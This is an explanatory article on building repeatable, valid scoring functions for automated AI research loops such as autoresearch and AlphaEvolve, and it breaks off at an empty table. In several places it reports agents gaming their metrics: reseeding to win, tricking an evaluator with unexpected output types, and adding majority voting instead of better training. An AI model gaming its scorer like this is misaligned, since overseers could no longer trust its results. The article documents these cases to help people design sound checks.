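# Reproducible, Deterministic Scoring Functions in Automated AI Research

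## What a scoring function does in an automated research loop

In automated AI research, AI systems run experiments on models and programs with little human help. The system writes a new program or a new recipe for training a model, runs it, checks the result and tries something else. A scoring function, or scorer, is the code that turns each result into a number, which the system uses to decide whether to keep or drop its work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That estimate covers all kinds of research work, not only scored experiments, and none of the work ran entirely without people.

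### The search loop

In its plainest form the search loop has four steps:

1. An AI agent proposes a candidate (a model, a program or a training recipe), usually by editing the best one so far.
2. The system runs the candidate.
3. The scorer turns the output into a number.
4. If the number beats the best on record, the candidate becomes the new starting point. If it doesn't, the system undoes the edit.

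Then the loop goes back to step 1, for as long as the budget lasts.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch* (2026), an automated research loop small enough to read in one sitting. Its agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent is instructed not to change, though the file isn't locked. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model and the training procedure. The human writes the plain-language instructions in `program.md`. Each candidate trains for five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), and then the scoring code reports one number, validation bits per byte. This measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100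 in a night.

Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The agent proposed the changes, and the score determined which ones were kept. The score also shaped what the agent tried next, since each new edit starts from the last version kept. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, applied the same design to economic forecasting. Across three searches and 661 experiments, Shin's loop kept 149 candidates, discarded 504 and logged 8 crashes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, concludes more generally that a loop can get only as good as the signal that stands in for human judgment.

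Critics told Karpathy that automatic tuning already existed. Kahn describes their comparison with AutoML, a family of methods that also search for better models in a scored loop but tend to choose what to try by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. An agent that writes arbitrary code has a much larger space to search, so it will produce candidates that the scorer's author never imagined.

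Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the same ingredients as autoresearch, but it maintains a population of programs instead of a single record holder. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran it on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs, has a language model write variations on them, and scores the variations with what Georgiev and colleagues call "a deterministic piece of code". Because a second-place program can still have descendants, the scorer has to rank many candidates sensibly, not just tell better from worse. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates. The harness (the scorer together with everything needed to run it) first checks that the program is well formed, then runs functional tests, and only then measures performance.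 A program that fails at the first gate gets a huge penalty, such as minus a trillion, and skips the expensive steps. The harness returns a single overall score, along with its components and any error messages, which the language model can use in its next attempt.

### Data splits and seeds

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a set of examples called the training data. Good performance on these examples doesn't show that the model will do well on new data, because it may have memorised them. So researchers compare candidate models on data held out of training, called the validation set.

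A search loop gradually weakens this protection. Autoresearch checks the validation score about a hundred times a night and keeps whatever improves it. After enough rounds, the winning candidate may perform better on that validation set than on text in general, even though no candidate trained on that set. The usual remedy is a held-out test set, a third portion of data that the loop never sees and that the researcher uses to score the result only after the search has ended. *MAGNET* (2026), whose loop uses one evaluation set to find errors, choose models and decide when to stop, recommends reserving a separate test set for final reporting for this reason. Many systems have no such division, and in most of them, according to *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), one score both guides the search and certifies the result.

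Shin's forecasting experiment shows what the extra portion can reveal. The agent looked for better ways to combine professional forecasts of euro area growth, and the score was the typical size of the forecast error on data up to 2016. The benchmark was a simple average of the forecasts, which is known to be hard to beat. The winners of all three searches beat it on that data, with errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller. Shin then assembled the data for 2017 to 2025, which had not been in the agent's workspace, and scored each winner on it. The first two still beat the simple average, by about 5% and 19%. The third did 9% worse than the average, although its search score had been slightly better than the first winner's. The later period has only 36 quarters, so Shin treats the significance tests on it as descriptive.

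Training also involves chance. A program typically sets a model's internal numbers randomly at the start and feeds it the data in shuffled order. The computer generates these random choices with a formula, and the formula's starting number is called the seed. Reusing a seed repeats the same choices, but changing it gives a slightly different model and a slightly different score, even though the recipe is no better or worse.

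A loop can easily count a better score as a real improvement when it isn't one. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure opened, a reader pointed out that the last "Kept Improvement" in Karpathy's progress chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had changed the seed and the metric had gone down, which counted as a success under the loop's rules. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing seeds and narrowing the validation split among the known ways single-score loops improve the metric and nothing else. Shin's instructions tell the agent to use a fixed seed whenever a candidate needs randomness.

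Fixing the seed does not make the whole search repeatable, because the language model that proposes candidates is also random. In *AlphaLab*, an automated research system from Morgan Stanley, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same search five times with the same harness and data. The best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 bits per byte, a spread about as wide as the gap between their best run and a simple keep-or-revert loop. The scorer did not cause this spread. A deterministic scorer returns the same number for the same candidate under the same stated conditions, but it does not ensure that the model proposes the same candidates in each run.

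### Repeatable, reproducible and valid

People use "reproducible" loosely, but scoring needs more precise terms. A score is repeatable if the same machine produces it again for the same candidate. It is reproducible if another party can obtain it, within a stated tolerance, on their own machines. It is valid if it measures what its users want to know.

Autoresearch results can be repeatable on one machine without being reproducible on another. A recipe might score 0.985 on a fast GPU tonight and again tomorrow, but 1.040 on a slower GPU with the same seed and data, because the slower GPU gets through less training in the same five minutes. Karpathy acknowledges that the fixed training time makes candidates comparable on one machine but prevents people on different hardware from comparing results.

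A score can be reproducible without being valid. A scorer that returns 0.7 for every submission is deterministic and gives every laboratory the same number, but it is useless. A less extreme example is scoring an agent's programs by whether they run without crashing, which is simple to check and should give much the same result everywhere. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 102 scientific data tasks where one version of Claude, allowed its best of three attempts, produced programs that ran 92.2% of the time but did the task correctly 32.4% of the time. Counting successful runs would overstate its success rate almost threefold. Averages can also mislead. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes candidates that had the best overall score but failed a test on particular regions.

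(Validity doesn't bring repeatability with it either. An experienced reviewer may judge exactly the right thing and still give the same paper a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Friday.)

Weak validity does more harm when a score guides a search, because the loop selects for whatever raises the score. For this reason, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematical study that used AlphaEvolve, interprets its results relative to the test set, the input features, the penalties and the stopping rule. In Shin's experiment, the written instructions told the agent to tune one particular forecasting method and not to combine it with others, but the scorer measured forecast error and had no penalty for breaking those instructions. The third search ended with a blend of 70% the intended method and 30% another. This was also the search whose winner did worse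 than the simple average on the later data.

### Why the scorer has to hold still

Even a valid scorer causes trouble if it shifts while the search is running. The loop compares numbers that it took at different times, and the best score on record may be hours old when a new candidate comes up against it. Write the score of candidate c at time t as

S_t(c) = q(c) + b_t

where q(c) is the score that c deserves and b_t is whatever the conditions add at that moment: a busy GPU, an updated software library, an altered data file. When a new candidate c′ at time 2 meets the record holder c from time 1, the loop sees

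S₂(c′) − S₁(c) = [q(c′) − q(c)] + (b₂ − b₁)

If the scorer's bias b stays the same across evaluations, it cancels when candidates are compared, so a stable scorer can still rank them correctly even when its absolute scores are slightly off. If b changes between evaluations, the change becomes part of the score difference and can't be distinguished from a change in quality using that difference alone.

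Such shifts don't average out over a long search, because the loop acts on them unequally. Suppose the record stands at 0.985 (lower is better). Another job on the machine finishes, training speeds up, and every score drops by 0.004. The agent then proposes a slightly harmful edit that would have scored 0.986 under the old conditions. It scores 0.982, and the loop keeps it. Then the other job starts up again. Building on the harmful edit, the agent finds a real improvement worth 0.002. This candidate scores 0.984, which is worse than the recorded 0.982, so the loop discards it. If the temporary shift had raised scores instead, the loop would have rejected some decent candidates for a while and then continued from a sound starting point.

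Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how favourable errors build up over whole runs. The errors came from small sets of test questions rather than a shifting scorer, but both affect a keep-if-better rule in the same way. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, kept each rewrite that scored better, and checked the results on 600 questions outside the loop. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions in the loop, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, so there were many bad rewrites that the loop could keep because of a favourable error.

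Hu and Tang also describe an effect they call lock-in, in which every later candidate has to beat the record holder's luck as well as its quality. Lock-in may do some good by making the loop more conservative about further changes, and their experiments don't establish how much real progress it prevents.

Rescoring the record holder alongside each new candidate corrects for a shifting scorer, because both are then subject to the same b. In a loop like autoresearch, where each score takes a five-minute training run, this would halve the number of experiments in a night. Shin's loop instead compares each new score with the best one in its log, as the four-step recipe suggests, so it depends on the scorer staying the same from the first entry to the last.

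A person running the same experiments by hand makes checks that nobody writes down. They would wonder why every result improved at two in the morning, and they wouldn't report a gain from a new random seed as a discovery. They would probably also look at a winning program before believing its score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes cases where this last check is needed, which it calls "meaningless progress". Some programs raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that tricked the evaluation function, even though AlphaEvolve cannot modify that function.

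An unattended loop has only the score, the rule for acting on it, and any checks built into the loop. AlphaLab has a supervising agent that steps in when more than 40% of recent experiments fail, but an experiment that finishes normally and reports a wrong number may not count as a failure. Hogan and colleagues warn that when the metric is wrong, "errors compound silently". In one of their own runs, a small model, GPT-5.1-mini, got the conversion to bits per byte wrong and then ran 33 experiments, with scores ranging from zero to infinity. It eventually diagnosed the error in its notes, but by then it had used up the budget.

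## Choosing what to measure and writing the scorer

Whoever writes a scorer has to decide what it measures, whether higher or lower is better, which unit it uses, how it combines several tasks, and what score a candidate gets if it crashes or only partly succeeds. They should make these decisions before the search starts, because the scorer has to stay the same throughout.

### The quantity

Two reasonable measures of the same goal can pick different winners. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Sakana AI. In one task, coding agents designed an optimiser, a program that searches for good settings, and the harness tested it by using it to train a simulated robot. The harness based the score on the robot's best result so far, averaged over 2,000 rounds of training. All four combinations of model and coding tool produced an optimiser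 that beat CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, on this average, but two of the four robots still performed poorly at the end of training.

An optimiser that improves quickly and then stalls gets a good average score over the run. The average suits someone limited to short runs, but not someone who will train to the end and use the final robot.

In another of their tasks, a change raised balanced accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, while balanced accuracy is the average of that share computed separately for each class. If 90% of the rows belong to one of two classes, a program that always guesses that class gets 90% ordinary accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy. A harness can record a few such quantities without letting the loop select on them. If the score rises while they fall, the author probably chose a wrong or incomplete quantity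 to score.

### Direction and scale

AlphaEvolve always maximises the score, so a scorer meant to reduce a program's response time has to return the time as a negative number. Google Cloud also asks for a monotone score, where a better candidate always gets a higher number. Scoring programs by how close their memory use comes to an 8 GB limit breaks this rule. A program that needs only 2 GB scores lower than one that needs 7 GB, so the search will favour programs that use more memory than necessary.

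Sign errors are easy to make. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) extends Karpathy's loop with reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a numerical reward after each experiment and trains it to earn more. The paper defines improvement as the old bits per byte minus the new, which is positive when the model gets better, but its reward formula puts a minus sign in front of that difference. Going from 0.995 to 0.990 would therefore earn −0.005, leaving aside a separate bonus for efficiency. The paper's pseudocode has the correct sign and gives +0.005. Anyone who implemented the reward formula instead would train the agent to make models worse.

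They also define the best configuration so far as the one with the highest reward, which is wrong because the reward measures only the improvement over the previous record. A candidate that lowers the record from 1.100 to 1.000 earns 0.100, and a later one that lowers it to 0.970 earns only 0.030, although it is the better model. The pseudocode is correct here too, because it compares the scores themselves.

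If the score has the wrong sign, the log of a running search will list kept candidates that are each worse than the one before. Scoring the starting program and a deliberately damaged copy before launch would catch the error sooner.

Scale matters less, but it affects how the language model reads the scores. In Google Cloud's example, a strong candidate scores 1e-7 and a weaker one scores 1e-8, and a model may not tell these apart in its prompt. Multiplying every score by the same large positive number makes the difference visible without changing the ranking.

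### The unit: bits per byte

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters produced by a program called a tokenizer. Prediction error is usually measured as the loss per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Loss per token is a poor score for comparing models with different tokenizers. Longer tokens are harder to guess, but the model has to guess fewer of them. Bits per byte corrects for this:

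score = (tokens × loss in nats per token) / (bytes × ln 2)

The product on top is the total loss over the whole text. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes spreads the total over a length that no tokenizer can change. Take a validation text of 1,000,000 bytes:

| | Tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
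| Tokenizer A | 250,000 | 2.77 | 692,500 | 0.999 |
| Tokenizer B | 200,000 | 3.40 | 680,000 | 0.981 |

B is better, despite its higher loss per token. A search that minimised loss per token would select A, and it could lower the loss much further by splitting the text into single bytes. A model at 1.0 bits per byte would then have a loss of only 0.69 nats per token, a quarter of A's 2.77, even though it predicts the text no better.

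In autoresearch, the agent is told not to change the tokenizer, so the correction matters most when comparing versions of the project. Karpathy suggests that people with small computers reduce the vocabulary from 8,192 tokens, perhaps to as few as 256, and bits per byte corrects for that change. He also suggests that they switch to a set of simple generated stories, but bits per byte doesn't correct for a change of text. The stories are more predictable, so a score on them can't be compared with a score on the original data.

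The unit also allows a rough sanity check. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that gives all 256 byte values equal probability scores 8. A scorer that flagged values outside this range would have caught some of the scores from GPT-5.1-mini's faulty conversion.

A wrong score inside the range is harder to spot. Jain and colleagues report 2.847 bits per byte for their starting model after five minutes on an H100, a fast Nvidia GPU. Red Hat (2026), a software company, ran autoresearch for the same time on the same type of GPU and got 0.9951. Different text and starting code could explain part of the gap, but a factor of nearly three is a lot. A loss in nats per token that nobody had converted to bits per byte would be about 2.847. Printing the token count, byte count and loss next to the score lets a reader check the conversion by hand.

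### Fixed time budgets

A score also depends on how much training the candidate gets. Autoresearch limits training to five minutes, excluding start-up and compilation. A large model that learns a lot from each step can therefore be compared fairly with a small one that completes more steps, and the agent can change the model size, batch size or architecture without anyone having to choose a fair number of steps. The search also finds the best model for the machine it runs on, which is what most people running it overnight want.

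The cost, as Karpathy acknowledges, is that scores depend on the machine. Red Hat's results show by how much, for the same starting code on two types of GPU:

| GPU | Training steps in 5 minutes | Validation bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 943 | 0.9951 |
| A100 | 384 | 1.1044 |

The gap in score between the GPUs is 0.109. Red Hat's agent then ran 198 experiments in a day on the H100 and improved the score by about 0.023, so the choice of GPU changed the score nearly five times as much as the whole search did. The five-minute budget also influenced what the agent found. Smaller batches allowed more steps in that time, which consistently beat making the model larger.

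A smaller hardware difference can do more damage because it can go unnoticed. In SkyPilot's *Scaling autoresearch*, an agent had 13 H100s and three slightly faster H200s, without being told that their speeds differed. Identical configurations scored about 0.005 lower (better) on the H200s, which completed about 9% more steps in the same time. By SkyPilot's account, the largest single improvement in that search came from discovering that wider models work better, which lowered the score by 0.004. A keep-if-better rule that ignored the type of GPU could have mistaken a move to an H200 for a larger improvement than that. The agent noticed the difference and began screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best ones on the H200s.

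Jain and colleagues state the case for fixed time as a proposition but don't prove it. They write that, with the same time budget and identical hardware, the order of any two configurations by bits per byte reflects "a genuine capability difference, not an artefact of different iteration counts". Requiring identical hardware deals with Red Hat's gap, because it rules out comparing an H100 score with an A100 score. It doesn't deal with another of SkyPilot's results. The agent compared two values, 0.03 and 0.05, for how far the learning rate should have fallen by the end of training, and 0.03 sometimes won on H100s but consistently lost on H200s.

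Both comparisons meet the proposition's conditions, and they disagree. SkyPilot's likely explanation is that with more steps it pays to keep the learning rate higher towards the end, which would make the order depend on the iteration count after all. "Sometimes" leaves room for chance on the H100s, so this is one suggestive case and not a clean refutation. Still, the proposition seems safe only if "capability" means performance after five minutes on this type of GPU, and then it says little more than that the scorer measures what it measures. (It also ignores the random variation between training runs, which can reverse a close result on any machine.)

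The alternative is to fix the number of training steps or the amount of text. Scores then depend much less on the speed of the machine, so others can reproduce them more easily. But a candidate can double the size of the model and take twice as long without being penalized. Lange and colleagues use both kinds of limit in one task, giving every candidate 1,765 steps and at most two hours.

Whichever limit the author picks, the harness should log the GPU and the number of steps beside each score, as the results format of *Autoresearch Benchmark* does. The length of the budget can change how agents rank, as Bespoke Labs found in its comparison of research agents over 24 hours on 29 tasks.

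### Combining several tasks

Google Cloud recommends starting with a single objective, because it is easier to debug. If several are needed, the scorer should first scale them to a similar range, since a quantity that can grow without limit will otherwise swamp one that stays between 0 and 1. It should then add them with weights instead of multiplying or dividing. If the score is accuracy divided by response time, for example, a program with 90% accuracy at 2 milliseconds gets 0.45, and one with 60% accuracy at 1 millisecond gets 0.60. The search will then give up much more accuracy for speed than most people would want.

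A common way to bring tasks to one range is to measure each against a baseline. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, had agents improve models for 36 prediction tasks, such as how long a drug stays in the body. For a candidate's result s and a baseline result b, the improvement I is

I = (s − b) / |b| when higher is better

I = (b − s) / |b| when lower is better

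Both versions are positive when the candidate beats the baseline, so errors and accuracies can go into one average. Ning and colleagues take the unweighted mean over all the tasks in a benchmark.

Dividing by the baseline gives tasks with a small baseline a great deal of influence. Here is an invented candidate on three tasks where higher is better:

| Task | Baseline | Candidate | Change | Relative improvement |
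|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −2.5% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −2.5% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | +0.03 | +30% |
| Mean | | | −0.003 | +8.3% |

The candidate got worse on two of the three tasks, and its average result fell slightly, but the scorer outputs a gain of 8.3%. A loop that acts on this number will focus on task 3.

The results of Ning and colleagues show a milder version. On one benchmark of 22 tasks, their final pipeline had a mean relative improvement of 0.013 on held-out data. One task, with a low baseline of 0.373, contributed 0.172 of the summed improvement of about 0.292. The mean for the other 21 tasks is under 0.006. That one task did improve a lot in absolute terms, from 0.373 to about 0.437, but the same rise from a baseline of 0.776 would have counted for less than half as much.

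A weak baseline inflates relative improvement. For the drug half-life task, Ning and colleagues' strong baseline scores 0.40 and a simpler one scores 0.14. A candidate that scores 0.42 improves on the strong baseline by 5% and on the simpler one by 200%. If the baseline is zero, relative improvement is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

Lange and colleagues combine tasks in several other ways. To score the robot optimisers, they set the starting program at 0 and CMA-ES at 1 and placed each candidate on that scale, which works as long as the two are far apart. For sparse autoencoders (tools that break a language model's internal activity into separate features), the score is the logarithm of reference error over candidate error. Halving the error raises this score by as much as doubling the error lowers it, whereas under the baseline formula halving adds 0.5 and doubling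 subtracts 1. The scorer averages these values for each of two language models and keeps the lower average. A good result on one model therefore can't make up for a poor result on the other, but progress on only the model with the higher average doesn't change the score.

Their task on tuning methods averages scores across three families of test problems and rejects any candidate that falls more than 0.01 below the starting program on any family. This looks like the best default for most searches over several tasks, since the mean rewards progress on every task and the limit on losses stops gains on one task from making up for damage to the others.

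### Crashes, timeouts and invalid output

Some candidates will produce no result, but the scorer still has to return something. *Negative Result Repository*, an essay on failed experiments in autoresearch, includes a log excerpt that records a crash with a score of 0.000000, which would be a perfect result in bits per byte. A separate column marks the row as a crash, so the loop has to read that column as well as the score. A script that looked only for the lowest score would select the crash as the best result, and no later candidate could beat it.

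Leaving failed tasks out of the average is just as bad. Suppose the starting program scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 on three tasks, for a mean of 0.63. A candidate that scores 0.8 on the first two and crashes on the third would have a mean of 0.8, so the loop would reward it for crashing on the hard task.

The failure value should therefore be at or below the worst legitimate score, and Lange and colleagues vary it by task. In one task, the score averages 12 combinations of network, training length and seed, and each failure counts as 0, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. A single crash lowers the score by at most a twelfth of the scale, so the agent can still see that the rest of its idea worked. In another task, any failure makes the whole score −2. That score measures the change in balanced accuracy, and the change can't be lower than −1, so a failed candidate always comes last.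 AlphaEvolve's penalty of minus a trillion also puts a failed program last when it applies to the whole program, but within an average it would swamp the other scores.

*ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for scientific AI agents, gives a failed episode the result of a simple reference method. This keeps the average in a sensible range, but an agent that would have done worse than the reference gets a better result by crashing. *ScienceClaw* reduces this problem by also marking the episode as unsuccessful.

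Sometimes a run fails because of the machine or the scorer. If a network failure gives a good idea a score of −2, the agent will learn to avoid the idea. *ScienceClaw* logs such failures and reruns the episode later. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which tests whether AI can reproduce published science, also treats them separately. It gives a scientific failure zero, but if the evaluator fails, it gives no score until someone has fixed the problem. The rule needs to specify which failures count as the machine's, because a failure caused by a candidate requesting too much memory can look exactly like a machine fault, and a retry would give that candidate a second chance that others don't get.

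A scorer can treat running out of time as a failure or as a normal ending. Autoresearch stops training after five minutes and scores the resulting model. In one of Lange and colleagues' language-model tasks, a candidate that needs more than three hours is invalid. A hard limit makes costs predictable, but a candidate that needs 2 hours 55 minutes may fail on a slightly slower machine.

Jain and colleagues go further and abort runs early when the learning curve predicts a poor result. They aborted 54% of experiments, after 38% of the time budget on average. An aborted run is supposed to receive a fixed penalty, but in their pseudocode the abort exits only the monitoring loop, and the next lines evaluate the half-trained model and overwrite the penalty. A log of successful runs wouldn't reveal this, so it's worth testing the scorer on a crash, a timeout and an empty file before the search begins.

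A scorer also needs a rule for incomplete output. The harness in *Scientist World* (2026) checks that every number in the reference results also appears in the candidate's score file, so a candidate can't leave out a metric it does badly on.

### Partial credit

A scorer that only distinguishes success from failure gives the loop nothing to work with until a candidate succeeds. In Google Cloud's example, programs play a tournament and the score is the number of matches won. Many candidates tie, and AlphaEvolve can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The remedy is to add a finer measure as a tie-breaker:

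score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w < 1

Suppose the score is the number of wins plus w times the fraction of possible points collected. With w = 0.5, three wins and 40% of the points score 3.2, and three wins and 60% score 3.3. Two wins score at most 2.5, so they can never beat three. With w = 2, two wins and 90% of the points score 3.8, which beats the 3.6 for three wins and 30%. The agent would then learn to collect points and lose matches. Too little partial credit produces long runs of identical scores in the log, and too much produces a score that climbs while the number of wins stays flat.

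Partial credit for correctness needs more care, because a wrong program can be very fast. Google Cloud's three-gate harness therefore tests correctness before performance. A program that runs but fails some functional tests gets a penalty based on the share it passes, so the agent can tell whether its repairs are working.

If the score is minus the response time in milliseconds, the smallest penalty for a wrong answer must exceed the longest time a correct program could take. For example, a correct program that takes 40 ms scores −40. Another program fails 5% of the tests, so the harness doesn't time it and enters 0 for performance. With a penalty of one point for each percent of tests failed, the second program scores −5 and beats the correct one.

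A simple pass mark still makes sense for a final verdict. *ScienceClaw* accepts a result only if it beats the reference method by a margin that its authors fixed before any run.

### A written contract

All these choices can go into one document that states what the candidate may do and what the scorer will do in return. Lange and colleagues publish several. One of the most complete is for improving TabICLv2, a model that classifies rows of a table after seeing some labelled example rows from the same table. Its main terms are:

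| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| The candidate's side | Artificial training data, model, training objective, training policy |
| The scorer's side | Real tables and their preparation, hidden labels, data splits, comparisons, score |
| Interface | Four operations: reset, train, predict, report status |
| Budget | 1,765 training steps and at most 7,200 seconds |
| Score | Mean improvement in balanced accuracy over the unmodified model, with equal weights |
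| Reference results | The harness stores them before the search, one set for each seed, and the candidate never sees them |
| Missing or damaged reference | The evaluation stops |
| Shuffled-label control | The model must do better with true example labels than with shuffled ones, by more than 0.01 |
| Reset control | Returning the model to its untrained state must change its predictions, and restoring the training must bring them back |
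| Invalid output or incomplete training | The whole evaluation scores −2 |
| Search | Seed 17, four real tables |
| Final score | New training run with seed 101, four different tables |

Each candidate's score is its difference from the reference results, which are the scores of the unmodified model. If a reference file went missing and the harness trained the reference again without reporting it, the new result would probably differ a little and shift every later score. It is safer for the harness to stop, which wastes a night at most.

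For the shuffled-label control, the scorer shuffles the labels of the example rows so that they no longer match the rows. A model that learns from the examples should then score much worse, while one that ignores them will score the same and fail the control, however high that score is. The control would also catch a candidate that had memorised the answers for those tables.

The final run uses a new seed because the winner may have suited seed 17 by luck, and new tables because the search has adapted to the old ones. As the contract states, one new seed doesn't show robustness across seeds. The contract also includes a warning about the output field for the spread between seeds, which is always zero when there is only one seed and could be mistaken for perfect stability.

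The candidate's own code reports how many training steps it has taken, and it could print a count such as 1,765 without doing any training. The contract therefore treats these counts as unverified, and anyone claiming that the training took place also has to review the source code.

In another task, Lange and colleagues asked agents to improve the training of a model that solves mathematics problems, but the instructions didn't require the testing method to stay fixed. In two of three runs with one coding tool, the agent had the model answer each question several times and take a majority vote, where the starting program had used a single answer. This raised accuracy without improving the training. The automatic checks passed these programs, and Lange and colleagues found them only by inspecting the code. The TabICLv2 contract assigns the comparisons and the score to the scorer, but a written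 rule only helps if the candidate can't edit the files that enforce it.

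## Making the scorer return the same number for the same candidate

Even with a complete contract, a scorer can give the same candidate two different scores. This rarely happens if the scorer only compares stored answers with the correct ones. It is more likely when the scorer has to run a language model to get the answers, as it does whenever the candidate is a model, a prompt or an agent. The model may answer the same question differently on a second run, even with every visible setting unchanged, and only one of the two answers may be right.

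### Sources of variation, in the order to remove them

It makes sense to start with the sources of variation that are largest and easiest to remove. They also hide the small ones. For example, nobody can spot a rounding difference while the model is still choosing words at random.

| Source | How to detect it | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ask one question 20 times on an idle machine | Turn sampling off, or give every request its own seed |
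| Seeds | Start the scorer twice and compare the first random numbers from each library | Set and log a seed for every library that draws random numbers |
| Data order | Log the question identifiers in the order the model receives them | Sort the questions, then shuffle them with a recorded seed |
| Library versions | Rescore in a freshly built environment | Pin exact versions in a container image |
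| Hardware | Rescore on another type or number of GPUs | Use one type and number for all scores that the loop compares |
| Numerical precision | Rescore with 32-bit arithmetic and compare the answers | Compute in 32 bits where the budget allows |
| Server load | Rescore alone, then alongside other requests | Use an engine whose results don't depend on load |

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one of the tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Above 0, it samples at random, favouring the more probable tokens.

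Random sampling can also be repeatable, but only if each request has its own seed. When all requests share one stream of random numbers, the numbers a request gets depend on which requests came before it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, solves this by letting the caller attach a seed to each request. The same input and seed then produce the same token even above temperature 0.

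Pinning software and hardware has a limit that is easy to overlook. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, summarises the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. With careful seeds and deterministic settings, training can repeat on one platform and one release, but PyTorch generally doesn't guarantee exact agreement between a CPU and a GPU. (A version that changes in the middle of a search causes a different problem, because the scorer may be perfectly repeatable before the change and after it.)

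A scorer that trains its candidates has more sources of variation to control. LMSYS got two identical reinforcement learning runs by going back to an older version of the attention code, turning on PyTorch's deterministic mode and using a fixed method to combine results across GPUs. These changes would not be enough under autoresearch's five-minute limit, because exact repetition needs a fixed number of training steps, and the number completed in five minutes can vary.

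Agents that use tools add a source of variation that no seed can control. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a web page, a database row or the time of day can change between two runs of the same agent. The harness has to give the agent recorded copies of these inputs.

### Why the order of addition matters

Sampling, seeds and versions are bookkeeping. Hardware, precision and load are harder, and all three act through the same piece of arithmetic.

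Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the small numbers make 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

The true answer is 1,008, and neither order is a mistake. Some real formats keep many more than three digits, but the common ones for language models don't. BF16, a 16-bit format, keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, the usual 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

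A GPU changes the order of addition because it splits sums among many processors. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the GPU has only that row to add up, it splits the row between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four such rows, it gives each processor whole rows and computes a + b + c + d. The same row's total can therefore differ in the last digit.

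Such a difference usually has no effect, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. In a test reported in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), the raw score of one token came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625 after the model had written about 280 tokens. BF16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so this was the smallest possible change, yet it reversed the order of the top two tokens.

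The model then continues from the token it picked, so everything after a flip can change. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal server traffic, generating 512 tokens each time. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities across 50 runs on each of four types of accelerator. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the formula that converts them to probabilities flattens out near 0 and 1. Long answers with many close choices between tokens are therefore the most likely to change between runs. Fu and colleagues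 suggest that a builder could estimate this risk from the token probabilities in a single run, but they haven't yet shown how well such an estimate predicts changes in a benchmark score.

### Sixteen bits against thirty-two

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects benchmark scores. They ran four open models, two of which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, in 12 configurations each: two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. They used greedy decoding, so in exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answers in all 12 configurations. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

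| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
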